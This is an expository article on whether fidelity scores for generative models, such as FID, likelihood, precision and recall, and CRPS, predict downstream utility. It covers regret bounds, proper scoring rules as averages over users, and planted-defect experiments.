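# Do Fidelity Metrics for Generative Models Predict Downstream Utility?

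## What fidelity scores measure and what downstream utility means

A generative model learns from data and then produces samples or forecasts, such as images, table rows, text, video, and weather or price scenarios. Researchers usually rank these models (generators, for short) by fidelity, or how closely their output matches real data or outcomes. People use the output to train other models, steer robots, or decide how much electricity to buy. Downstream utility means how well such a task goes.

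A generative model with higher fidelity is not always more useful. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) compared versions of a world model, a learned simulator that predicts a scene's next state from its present state and an action. A planner used each version to steer an agent through a two-room maze. The agent reached 13 of 50 distant goals with the version that had the smallest measured one-step prediction error, 0.116, and 40 with a version that had an error of 0.829.

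Whether fidelity predicts utility matters because people often can't measure utility directly. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) accept a stand-in metric only where the quantity of real interest is impractical to measure. *Metrics That Matter*, a survey of synthetic tables by Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, mentions synthetic census data and health records, which people often produce before anyone knows what analyses will follow.

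### Fidelity metrics

Likelihood was long the standard score. It applies to generators that assign a probability density to every possible sample, and it averages the logarithm of that density over N real examples:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_{\text{model}}(x_i)$$

Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, describes two examples from Theis and colleagues in which log-likelihood doesn't reflect sample quality. The first model places a narrow bell curve around each training image, so it produces excellent pictures but gives new real images a very low density. The second mixes a good model, at a weight of 1%, with a bad one at 99%. Although 99% of its samples are bad, the density of each real image is at most a hundred times lower than under the good model alone. The log-likelihood therefore drops by at most ln 100, about 4.6, which is small compared with a total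 that grows with the number of pixels. Many image generators also don't provide a likelihood.

Feature distances need only samples. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each set (r for real, g for generated):

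$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. The squared distance between the means grows as the average features of the generated set move away from those of the real set. The trace term, Tr, compares how the features spread and vary together, and it is zero when the two covariances are equal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², so if the generated mean is off by 1 and the generated standard deviation is 1 instead of 2, the FID is 2.

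The formula uses only the mean and covariance, so two visibly different sets can score a perfect 0. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two pentagons of points. The absolute scale is also hard to interpret. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), real validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, score 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators have reported scores of about 1.5 or less, yet people can still tell their images from real ones.

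Kernel distances compare samples pairwise instead of summarizing each set by its mean and covariance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity among real samples to the average similarity among generated samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is MMD computed on Inception features.

A single distance can't distinguish images that look wrong from images that look too much alike, so precision and recall measure the two faults separately. Each real image gets a ball in feature space that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. Coverage is the share of the real images' balls that contain a generated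 image. But the balls can be far too large. When Vashist and colleagues corrupted 5,000 photographs with increasing noise until the damage was plain to see, precision stayed at 1.00 throughout. Räisä and colleagues ran this family of metrics through simple artificial tests, and every metric failed many of them.

Numerical forecasts allow a more direct comparison. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the gaps between forecast and outcome. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large misses more weight. The best single forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and the median under absolute error, but a user may need neither. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) considers a solar producer who commits to an output in advance and pays r times as much per unit of shortfall as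 per unit of surplus. The commitment with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at 1/(r + 1), which is the 25th percentile for r = 3. Under that penalty, one model had a lower cost than a blend of several models with a better RMSE, though the calculation leaves out storage and charging demand.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole predictive distribution for one number. Lettner et al. (2026), in *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, give two equivalent forms, where F(u) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most u, y is the actual outcome, and Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast:

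$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(u)-\mathbf{1}\{u\ge y\}\right)^2du=\mathbb{E}|Y-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Suppose a forecast gives even odds to 10 and 20 megawatts of wind power, and the outcome is 12. The average distance from forecast to outcome is (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Two draws from the forecast differ by 10 half of the time, so their average difference is also 5. CRPS subtracts half of that difference from the average distance, which gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A forecast of exactly 15 has no spread, so its score is its absolute error, 3. CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true distribution. The energy score extends CRPS to several numbers, such as the output of many wind farms, by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors.

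### Measures of utility

For generated training data, the most common measure is the train-on-synthetic score, which comes from training a model on generated data alone and testing it on real data. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied this score to large image generators and found that top-1 accuracy fell 27.9% when the training images came from BigGAN-deep, then a leading generator. Augmentation gain instead measures the improvement from adding generated data to existing real data.

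Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, write both as ratios. Let a_r be the test score after training on real data and a_g the score after training on generated data only. Let a_rg be the score after training on the real and generated data together, and a_rr the score after adding an equal amount of fresh real data instead. Then

$$\text{Quality}=\frac{a_g}{a_r},\qquad \text{Utility}=\frac{a_{rg}-a_r}{a_{rr}-a_r}$$

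with both values cut off at 0 and 1. Their "Utility" is thus the augmentation gain as a share of what real data would have brought.

A generator that has memorised its training set and returns it unchanged gets a Quality of 1, the top mark, because a classifier trained on the copies is as good as one trained on the originals. Its Utility is near 0, because adding the copies to the originals brings no new information. If accuracy is 0.80 on the original data and 0.84 with fresh real data added, the copies leave it near 0.80. Accuracy can even fall in a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest examples, because duplicates use up votes. Fidelity metrics still score the copies well. Vashist and colleagues report an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 actual ImageNet training images, and Simionescu and Costa found that local similarity rose and augmentation gains fell as they increased the share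 of copies.

Generated images with poor fidelity scores can still be useful for training. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026), land-cover mapping models scored 76.5 when trained on real images alone and 77.6 when trained with added images from the generator that had the worst FID and the worst realism ratings.

For robots and other agents, the natural measure is the task success rate, preferably from a closed-loop test, in which the system acts, sees the result and acts again, so that errors carry forward. One world model can have several such rates. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a world model: producing training data for a robot's controller, replacing the real environment when testing controllers, and planning the robot's actions itself. A controller trained on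 data from a world model named WoW adjusted a bottle in 45% of attempts, while WoW as the planner succeeded in 20%. A success rate also depends on the whole system. When Singh kept the accurate simulator from the opening example and changed only how the planner measured distance to the goal, the system went from reaching 13 of 50 goals to reaching 49.

For purchases, bids and warnings, the measure is money, or something that works like money. A cost function c(a, y) gives the cost of action a under outcome y. The user picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast F, written a*(F), and pays whatever the real outcome then brings. Regret is the extra expected cost of acting on F and not on the true distribution P:

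$$\text{Regret}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\,c(a^*(F),Y)-\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\,c(a^*(P),Y)$$

If covering an orchard costs 1 and frost damage to uncovered trees costs 5, covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%. Suppose the true chance is 25%. A grower who trusts a forecast of 15% leaves the trees uncovered, at an expected cost of 1.25 instead of 1, so the regret is 0.25. A forecast of 60% is much further from the truth, but it leads the grower to cover the trees, so the regret is zero.

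The two kinds of measure overlap more than they appear to. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) point out in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that every bounded cost function yields a proper scoring rule, which grades each forecast by the cost of the action it leads to, and that every proper scoring rule comes from some cost function. Ranking forecasts by CRPS therefore ranks them by their usefulness to a particular user, whose costs may be very different from the orchard owner's.

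### Three meanings of "predicts"

"Fidelity predicts utility" can mean that a low enough error guarantees a good result, a claim that one counterexample refutes. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes 512 images that an optimiser made from noise by matching their Inception mean and covariance to the reference. Their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real images in the same comparison, yet they were unrecognisable. Such a contrived set is weak evidence about ordinary generators, though. Even a valid guarantee doesn't settle which model to use. If regret can never exceed ten times the error, models with errors of 0.1 and 0.2 have regret of at most 1 and 2, and the less accurate model may still have lower regret.

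Developers usually want to know that lowering a generator's error makes it more useful, but error and usefulness can fall together. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed, as a control, a training term that keeps a world model's internal representation varied. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but closed-loop success fell on every task. This happens because if all scenes collapse to nearly the same internal code, the next code is easy to predict but useless for planning.

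A less flawed model can show the same effect on a small scale. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives the example of a battery that can buy one megawatt-hour now and sell it later, at a total trading cost of 4. The forecast prices are 7 and 14, and the real ones are 5 and 10. The forecast gap of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 1. Correcting the second forecast to 10 cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but it also narrows the forecast gap to 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing. Often, better scores have little effect on utility. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), a study of scheduling power plants around wind and solar output, a 12% better energy score changed operating cost by less than 0.1%.

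A buyer choosing between finished models by fidelity score only needs the better-scoring model to tend to be the more useful one. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compares two driving simulators. Vista leads on video fidelity, but Epona leads on every measure of whether the video follows the driver's actions, which tests of driving systems depend on. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), language models forecast the effects of changing a company and also choose a plan. Luna's forecasts beat a no-effect baseline by 59% and Qwen Flash's by 55%, but Luna's plans were worth 0.7% of the cost of changing nothing, compared with 5.3% for Qwen Flash's. These pairs show that choosing by score can go wrong. Measuring how often it does requires many models and a way to compare their ranking by fidelity with their ranking by utility.

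### Rank correlation

Most studies use Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ, which both run from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For n models without ties, Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between a model's places in the two rankings. Kendall's τ goes through all the pairs and compares the number that both scores put in the same order, C, with the number they put in opposite orders, D:

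$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In Singh's maze, the three versions with a measured one-step error had errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 and reached 13, 7 and 40 goals, respectively. They rank 1, 2, 3 by accuracy and 2, 3, 1 by success. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ is −0.5. One pair agrees and two disagree, so Kendall's τ is −1/3. The middle version reached the fewest goals, which doesn't fit Singh's description of success as running inversely to accuracy. Even a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in six with only three models.

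Lower is better for FID and most errors, which affects how to read the sign of τ. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025), a study of retinal images, an ideal metric would therefore have a τ of −1 with the downstream score. In one comparison, FID had a τ of −0.14, which was not statistically significant. If there are no ties, the generator with the lower FID was the more useful one in 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

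Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps between models, so swapping two nearly equal models counts the same as swapping two neighbours in the ranking that differ widely in quality. Pearson's r accounts for the gaps, but it assumes a linear relation, and a single extreme model can dominate it. Shang and colleagues report an r of 0.36 between their overall video-quality score and planning success. They tested planning on six models, and if each model is one data point, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91.

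## What the mathematics guarantees

A close enough match to the true distribution guarantees good decisions if the measure of closeness is strict enough. One such measure is the total variation distance, written d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of outcomes. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, and the true chance of rain is 40% but a forecast gives 30%, then d is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

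### A bound on regret

Suppose that all the costs a user could face lie within a range R, so that the worst result costs at most R more than the best. Replacing the true distribution P with the forecast F moves a share d of the probability from some outcomes to others, and moving it changes the cost by at most R. The expected cost of any fixed action therefore changes by at most dR. Write a_F for the cheapest action according to the forecast and a_P for the action that is truly cheapest. Then

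$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_P\,c(a_F,Y)&\le \mathbb{E}_F\,c(a_F,Y)+dR\\&\le \mathbb{E}_F\,c(a_P,Y)+dR\\&\le \mathbb{E}_P\,c(a_P,Y)+2dR\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines each replace one distribution with the other, which adds dR. The second line holds because a_F minimizes expected loss under F. Regret is the difference between the expected losses at the two ends of the chain, so it is at most 2dR.

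The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a user must predict whether an event will happen, and loses R if wrong and nothing if right. The event's true probability is 60%, but the forecast is just under 50%, so d is about 0.1. The user predicts that it won't happen, for an expected loss of 0.6R instead of the 0.4R from the opposite prediction. The regret is 0.2R, about the most the bound allows.

Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, use this argument to analyse decisions based on generated scenarios, and they extend it to other distances, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average amount by which the forecast's log-density falls short of the true distribution's. Regret is at most √2 · R · √KL. Log-likelihood measures the same shortfall up to a constant, so a model with a likelihood close to the best possible does have a guarantee. But regret can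 never exceed R, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 0.5. The mixture that Borji describes, which draws 99% of its samples from a bad model, can have a divergence of 4.6. The bound is then about 3R, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Total variation is hard to use because two finite collections of photographs normally have no image in common, so the distance between the collections is 1 even if both come from the same source. This is one reason developers compare summaries of features.

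### Why FID gives no such bound

Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator returns −1 or +1 with equal probability. The generator's mean is also 0, and its standard deviation is also 1 because every output lies exactly 1 away from the mean. Both terms of the Fréchet distance are therefore zero. But the normal distribution has a 4.6% chance of producing a value more than 2 away from 0 and a 38% chance of producing one within 0.5 of 0, while the generator never produces either.

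Suppose that an outcome beyond 2 costs a user 1,000 and that protection costs 1. A user who trusts the coin doesn't buy protection and loses about 45.5 on average, for a regret of 44.5. If the loss is a million, the regret is about 45,500, and the Fréchet distance is still zero. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, because a normal outcome is never exactly −1 or +1, so the bound of 2dR holds but gives no useful guarantee.

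The coin is the simplest case of a general method. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how to match the mean and covariance of any target using two points for each direction in which the target varies. For the 2,048 Inception features, at most 4,096 points are enough for an FID of zero. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that researchers use the same formula for video and protein structures, with features from other networks, so the same weakness applies there.

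When two distributions in feature space are normal, FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them, as Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. This is the smallest mean squared distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions of other shapes, the formula gives only a lower bound. Turning the normal distribution into the coin requires a mean squared distance of at least 0.40, achieved by moving every positive outcome to +1 and every negative one to −1, while the formula gives 0.

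A small Wasserstein distance, unlike a small FID, limits regret for some users. If a one-unit change in the outcome changes the cost of an action by at most k, regret is at most 2k times the distance. This condition excludes the user above, whose cost jumps from 0 to 1,000 as the outcome passes 2. Berthet and colleagues propose a metric that averages one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over many directions in feature space and is zero only when the two feature distributions are the same. In their tests, it separated real from generated images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. These tests concern fidelity, and a user's costs may also depend on something the features leave out.

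For some users, the Fréchet distance is enough to bound the regret. If the cost of a decision a is (a − y)² when the outcome is y, the best decision is the mean of the forecast, and the regret is the squared gap between the forecast mean and the true mean. That squared gap is the first term of the Fréchet distance, so the regret can't exceed the distance. But the guarantee applies only if the user's costs are quadratic in the same numbers that the metric compares.

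### A better score and a worse decision

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. When two forecasts are both imperfect, though, the one that is less useful to a particular user can still score better.

Suppose someone plans an outdoor event every day. Renting a tent costs 1, and rain without a tent costs 10. Half the days have a 5% chance of rain, and the other half have a 20% chance. A tent is worth renting when the chance of rain exceeds 1/10, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) gives this rule for warnings in general. The planner should therefore rent a tent only on the wetter days. The average cost is then 0.5 on drier days and 1 on wetter days, or 0.75 overall.

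| Forecast | Drier days (true chance 5%) | Wetter days (true chance 20%) | Mean squared distance from the truth | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 9.8% | 0.0052 | 1.25 |
| Constant | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.0056 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 2% | 45% | 0.0317 | 0.75 |

Model A is exactly right on drier days, but its 9.8% forecast on wetter days is just below the 10% threshold, so the planner never rents a tent and pays (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 on average. With the constant forecast, the planner always rents one and pays 1. Model B's forecasts are much too low on drier days and much too high on wetter ones, but they are always on the correct side of 10%, so the planner makes the best choice every day. Ranking the three forecasts by error therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by cost.

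The bound of 2dR holds for all three. The range R is 10, and for a yes-or-no event d is the gap between the two probabilities. Averaged over the days, the bound allows a regret of 1.02 for model A, 1.5 for the constant forecast and 2.8 for model B. The actual regrets are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which is the opposite order, so a guarantee can be true for every model and still be useless for choosing among them.

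### Scores as averages over users

Squared error puts model B last because it takes account of many users other than this planner. To see this, set the loss to 1, so that protection costs some number c between 0 and 1. Let p be the true chance of the event and q the forecast. Protection costs c, and going without costs p on average. The user protects when q exceeds c, and should protect when p exceeds c. The choice is therefore wrong only when c lies between p and q, and then the regret is |p − c|. Averaging over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives

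$$\int_0^1 \text{regret}(c)\,dc=\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}|p-c|\,dc=\frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

The middle expression is the area of a right triangle with two sides of length |p − q|. Squared error is therefore twice the average regret of a population in which every cost-to-loss ratio is equally common.

In practice, we observe only whether an event happened, not its true probability p. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability q and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Its expected value is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the same for every forecast, so on average the Brier score ranks forecasts in the same order as (p − q)².

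The next table shows the regret per day for planners who face different tent prices, with the loss from rain still at 10.

| Tent price | Model A | Constant | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average over all prices from 0 to 10 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.159 |

Model A is perfect at a tent price of 0.9 and the worst of the three at a price of 1. Model B scores badly mostly because planners whose tents cost between 2 and 4.5 rent one on wetter days when they shouldn't. The last row is the squared error multiplied by 5, half the loss of 10.

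Classification accuracy corresponds to a single user, for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a cutoff at 50%, all three forecasts predict a dry day every time and have the same accuracy, 87.5%. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three, and few papers used the Brier score.

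Other proper scores represent other populations. Every well-behaved proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum over cost ratios:

$$S(q,y)=\int_0^1 S_c(q,y)\,\nu(dc)$$

S_c is the avoidable cost for a user with ratio c. It is c if the user protects against the event and it doesn't occur, 1 − c if the user doesn't protect and it does, and 0 otherwise. The weight ν sets how much each kind of user counts. Any choice of non-negative weights gives a proper score, because no forecast gives any of these users a lower average avoidable cost than the true probability does. According to Flores and colleagues, Shuford and colleagues found the integral form in 1966. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a single method of comparison that covers all proper scores and all simple two-way decisions. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes such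 a score as the expected payoff from a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, for someone who doesn't yet know which will come up.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for the two most common scores. The Brier score uses the constant weight 2. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what actually happened, uses 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 for a user with a ratio of 50% and about 200 for a user with a ratio of 0.5%, so the log score mostly reflects people who can guard cheaply against rare disasters. The two scores can therefore rank forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecast gives it 0.01% while another gives it 4%. The squared error is 0.0001 for the first and 0.0009 for the second, so the Brier score favours the first. The expected log score falls short of the best possible by 0.036 for the first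 and 0.017 for the second, so the log score favours the second.

The same reasoning applies to CRPS, because its integrand at each threshold u is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most u. CRPS is therefore twice the avoidable cost summed over every cost ratio and every threshold. The thresholds that matter to a grid operator who cares only about very low wind contribute very little to this sum.

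Changing the weights is the obvious remedy when something is known about the users. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a plausible interval of cost ratios, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy. On that interval, which corresponds to tent prices from 0.5 to 2, model B has zero regret and ranks first. Model A has an average regret of 0.17 and the constant forecast has 0.19, so the planner who pays exactly 1 would still choose wrongly between those two by this measure.

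Such reversals also occur in measured data. Suppose a language model gives probabilities p and p′ for the same event through two different interfaces. Averaging the two lowers the expected Brier score by (p − p′)²/4 compared with picking one at random, whatever the event's true probability. *Probability Contracts* (2026) nevertheless reports a higher average loss after averaging in 3 of 20 combinations of model configuration and cost.

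### Forecasts that are better for every user

One forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, every such score is a weighted sum of the costs S_c, so comparing the two forecasts at every cost ratio is enough to check for dominance. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves this and extends it to forecasts of means and quantiles. It also recommends plotting each forecast's average cost against the cost ratio, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good for every user. The tent table is a coarse version of such a diagram, and none of its three columns is at least as good as another in every row.

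One forecast dominates another if it always lies between the other forecast and the true probability. A model that gave 5% and 15% would be at least as good as model A for every planner, because 15% lies between 9.8% and 20%. The constant forecast of 12.5% is better than model A on wetter days but worse on drier ones, so some planners gain and others lose.

The direction of a correction matters as well as its size. In the battery example from *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, the correction brought the price closer to the truth. But the decision depended on the gap between the two prices, and the correction pushed that gap below both its true value and the trading cost.

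One forecaster can also dominate another by having more information. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that, if two forecasters both make perfect use of what they know, the one who knows more is better for every user. Tsyplakov later showed that a forecaster who makes perfect use of their information dominates anyone working from the same information or less, even if the other forecaster uses it imperfectly. In the tent example, 12.5% is the correct forecast for someone who can't tell the two kinds of day apart. Someone who can tell them apart and forecasts 5% and 20% is better for every planner. Model A also distinguishes the two kinds of day, but it uses that information badly, and the planner in the example is worse off with it than with the constant forecast.

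Real models nearly always misuse some of their information, and competing models often rely on different data. Ehm and colleagues conclude that these theorems don't readily apply in practice and that different proper scores may rank real forecasts differently. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes dominance as rare. A developer can still test for dominance, because comparing models at each cost ratio requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

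### Theorems on generated data

When people use generated data to train another model, the decision is which model to fit, and its cost is the number of mistakes on real data. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, study a classifier that predicts one of two labels from a set of features. They ask how much worse the best classifier of a given type is when one chooses it on generated instead of real data. In the worst case over all types of classifier, the extra error rate is at most

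$$2\,\text{TV}(P_X,P_{\tilde X})+C\left(\lVert\tilde\eta-\eta\rVert+\text{a higher-order term}\right)$$

The first term is twice the total variation distance between the real and generated feature distributions. It matches 2dR with R = 1, since each mistake has a loss of 1. The second term depends on how much the generated probability of each label, η̃, differs from the real one, η, at the same features. C is an unspecified constant, and the result assumes that few cases have a true label probability close to 50%.

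The distance can be large without harming the classifier. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the feature is a number between −1 and 1, and the label is positive with probability 80% on the right half and 20% on the left half. Let 90% of real points fall on the right and 90% of generated points fall on the left. The total variation distance is 0.8, so the first term alone is 1.6, which is more than any error rate could be. Yet a classifier that splits the line at zero learns the same rule from either data set, with an error rate of 20%. Xu and colleagues show that, in general, the distribution of the features makes no difference when the classifier's type includes the best possible rule and the more likely label at every feature value is the same in the generated data as in the real data.

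If a classifier type doesn't include the best rule, mismatched features can reverse its ranking against another type. In another of their examples, the label is always positive on the right half and negative on the left, but the classifiers see only the distance from zero and predict a positive label when it exceeds a cutoff. Type 1 allows cutoffs from 0 to 1/2, and type 2 allows only cutoffs from 1/4 to 1/3. Suppose 80% of real points and 20% of generated points fall on the right. Trained on real data, type 1 chooses a cutoff of 0 and has a 20% error rate, while type 2 chooses 1/4 and has a 35% error rate. Trained on generated data, they choose 1/2 and 1/3, and their error rates on real data are 50% and 40%. Type 1 now does worse because its wider range of cutoffs lets it adapt more to the generated data. Testing on generated data would not reveal the reversal, because type 1 has the lower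 error rate there, 50% compared with 60% for type 2.

Their ranking theorem concerns two types of classifier, trained on generated data and compared by their error rates on real data. This comparison is guaranteed to rank the two types correctly if the difference in quality between them is large enough to outweigh the error in the generated labels. The required difference depends on how often the real and generated features differ greatly in density. If the better type includes the best possible classification rule and the generated labels are correct, the ranking is correct however much the real and generated features differ.

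Xu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on four sets of inputs. Set 4 contains exactly the terms that determine the true label, and sets 1 to 3 are simpler. They replaced part of the real features with uniform random ones, generated the labels with a random forest, and trained the classifiers on the resulting data. Over 100 repetitions, they counted how often tests on real data put the classifiers in the right order.

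| Share of real features | Set 1 against set 3 (small difference) | Set 1 against set 2 (larger difference) | Set 4 against any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 39% | 81% | 100% |
| 60% | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| 80% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With mostly artificial features, the closest comparison came out wrong about two times in three. Comparisons with the correct set were never wrong. In a further test on images of handwritten digits, three networks trained on real images had accuracies of 96.2%, 97.7% and 99.0%. They ranked in the same order even when trained on images from a generator that was early in its own training. These results concern choosing among classifiers for a fixed generator, and the theorem doesn't cover a developer's choice among generators.

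The remaining result concerns decisions made directly from generated scenarios. Hong and colleagues consider a shop that learns the distribution of demand given the weather and other known conditions. The shop then generates m demand scenarios for the day ahead and orders the stock that is cheapest on average across them. They bound the expected regret by

$$C\left(n^{-\alpha}(\log n)^{b}+m^{-1/2}\right)$$

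where n is the number of past observations and C and b are constants. The first term comes from the 2dR argument and reflects how fast the total variation distance shrinks with more data. The second is the error from using a limited number of scenarios. To halve the second term, the shop needs four times as many scenarios. But no number of scenarios will reduce the first.

The exponent α can be small. For one kind of diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, it is β/(2β + k + l), where k is the number of known conditions, l is the number of uncertain quantities, and β is a smoothness parameter that is higher when probabilities change more gradually. With k = l = 4 and β = 2, α is 1/6, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. One method that learns the expected cost of each order directly, without a generator, has an exponent of β/(2β + k), where β now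 measures the smoothness of the expected cost. With the same values of β and k, the exponent is 1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If the expected cost is rougher (β = 1) and the distribution is smoother (β = 4), the exponents swap and the generator needs less data. These are upper bounds, so they suggest which method will do better but don't prove it, and Hong and colleagues don't find a universal winner.

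A generator also lets several departments with different costs use the same scenarios, and a small total variation distance limits each department's regret. The guarantee fails when the decision changes the outcome, such as when a shop sets a price that affects demand. It also covers only one decision at a time, and errors can build up when a system acts repeatedly on its own predictions.

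## Experiments in which the right answer is known in advance

A researcher who plants a defect in a data set, or simulates the world the data come from, knows the right answer before computing any score. If the score then moves the wrong way, the metric is at fault. Such reversals are mathematically possible, and these experiments show which metrics produce them and why.

### One model, several verdicts

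Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, argued that likelihood, the visual quality of the samples and a third common score are largely independent when the data are high-dimensional. One of their constructions is the mixture Borji describes, which puts 1% of its weight on a good model and 99% on a bad one, such as random noise. They also asked how well this mixture would do at a task such as naming the object in a photograph.

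Let p be the good model and q the noise, each with its own way of assigning labels to images. To label a given image x, one first works out how likely it is that x came from p and not q. Bayes' rule gives

$$\alpha=\frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)}=\frac{1}{1+99\,q(x)/p(x)}$$

The mixture's label probabilities are a weighted average of those of p, with weight α, and those of q, with weight 1 − α. For a real photograph, p(x) is far larger than q(x). If the log-densities differ by only 10, α is 99.5%, and for images of 32 by 32 pixels the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands. The mixture therefore labels photographs almost exactly as the good model does. Its samples, however, look bad enough that a viewer would reject the model, and they would also be poor training data for a classifier.

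If q returns stored training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look real, so almost any model can produce convincing samples this way with little loss in likelihood.

The third score was the Parzen window estimate, which researchers used when they could not compute a model's likelihood. They drew samples from the model, centred a small bell curve on each, and measured the density that the combined curves gave to real test images. Real training images are draws from the true distribution, so no generator should beat them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the training images scored 243. Theis and colleagues sorted these images into 10,000 groups with k-means clustering and built a "generator" that returns one of the 10,000 group averages at random. It scored 313, the best of the models they compared, although it gives no density to any new image.

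An average can get the best score because it is usually closer to a new member of the group than another member is. If the members scatter independently around their average, the expected squared distance from a new member to the average is half the expected squared distance to another member. Any score built on squared distance has this bias, and the cell experiments below show that it has also caused problems outside image generation.

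Theis and colleagues also fitted a single bell curve to data that fell into several clusters. The fit with the highest likelihood covered every cluster and the empty space between them, while the fit with the lowest MMD covered one cluster well and ignored the rest. An image compression program needs the first model because it must encode any image it is given, while a program that fills a hole in a photograph may need only one plausible answer.

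### Planting defects in a perfect generator

Simionescu and Costa call their set of tests GUIDE. It has four measures, of which two, Quality and Utility, compare the accuracy of classifiers trained on different data. The other two measure resemblance. For Indistinguishability, one trains a classifier to tell real samples from generated ones. If its accuracy is a, averaged over the two kinds of sample, then

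$$\text{Indistinguishability}=1-2\,|a-0.5|$$

Guessing, which is right 50% of the time, gives a score of 1, and perfect separation of real from generated samples gives 0. Similarity is based on the share p of each sample's nearest neighbours within its class that are generated. The sample's score is the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when half the neighbours are generated and 0 when all or none are. Simionescu and Costa average this score over the samples in each class and then combine the classes.

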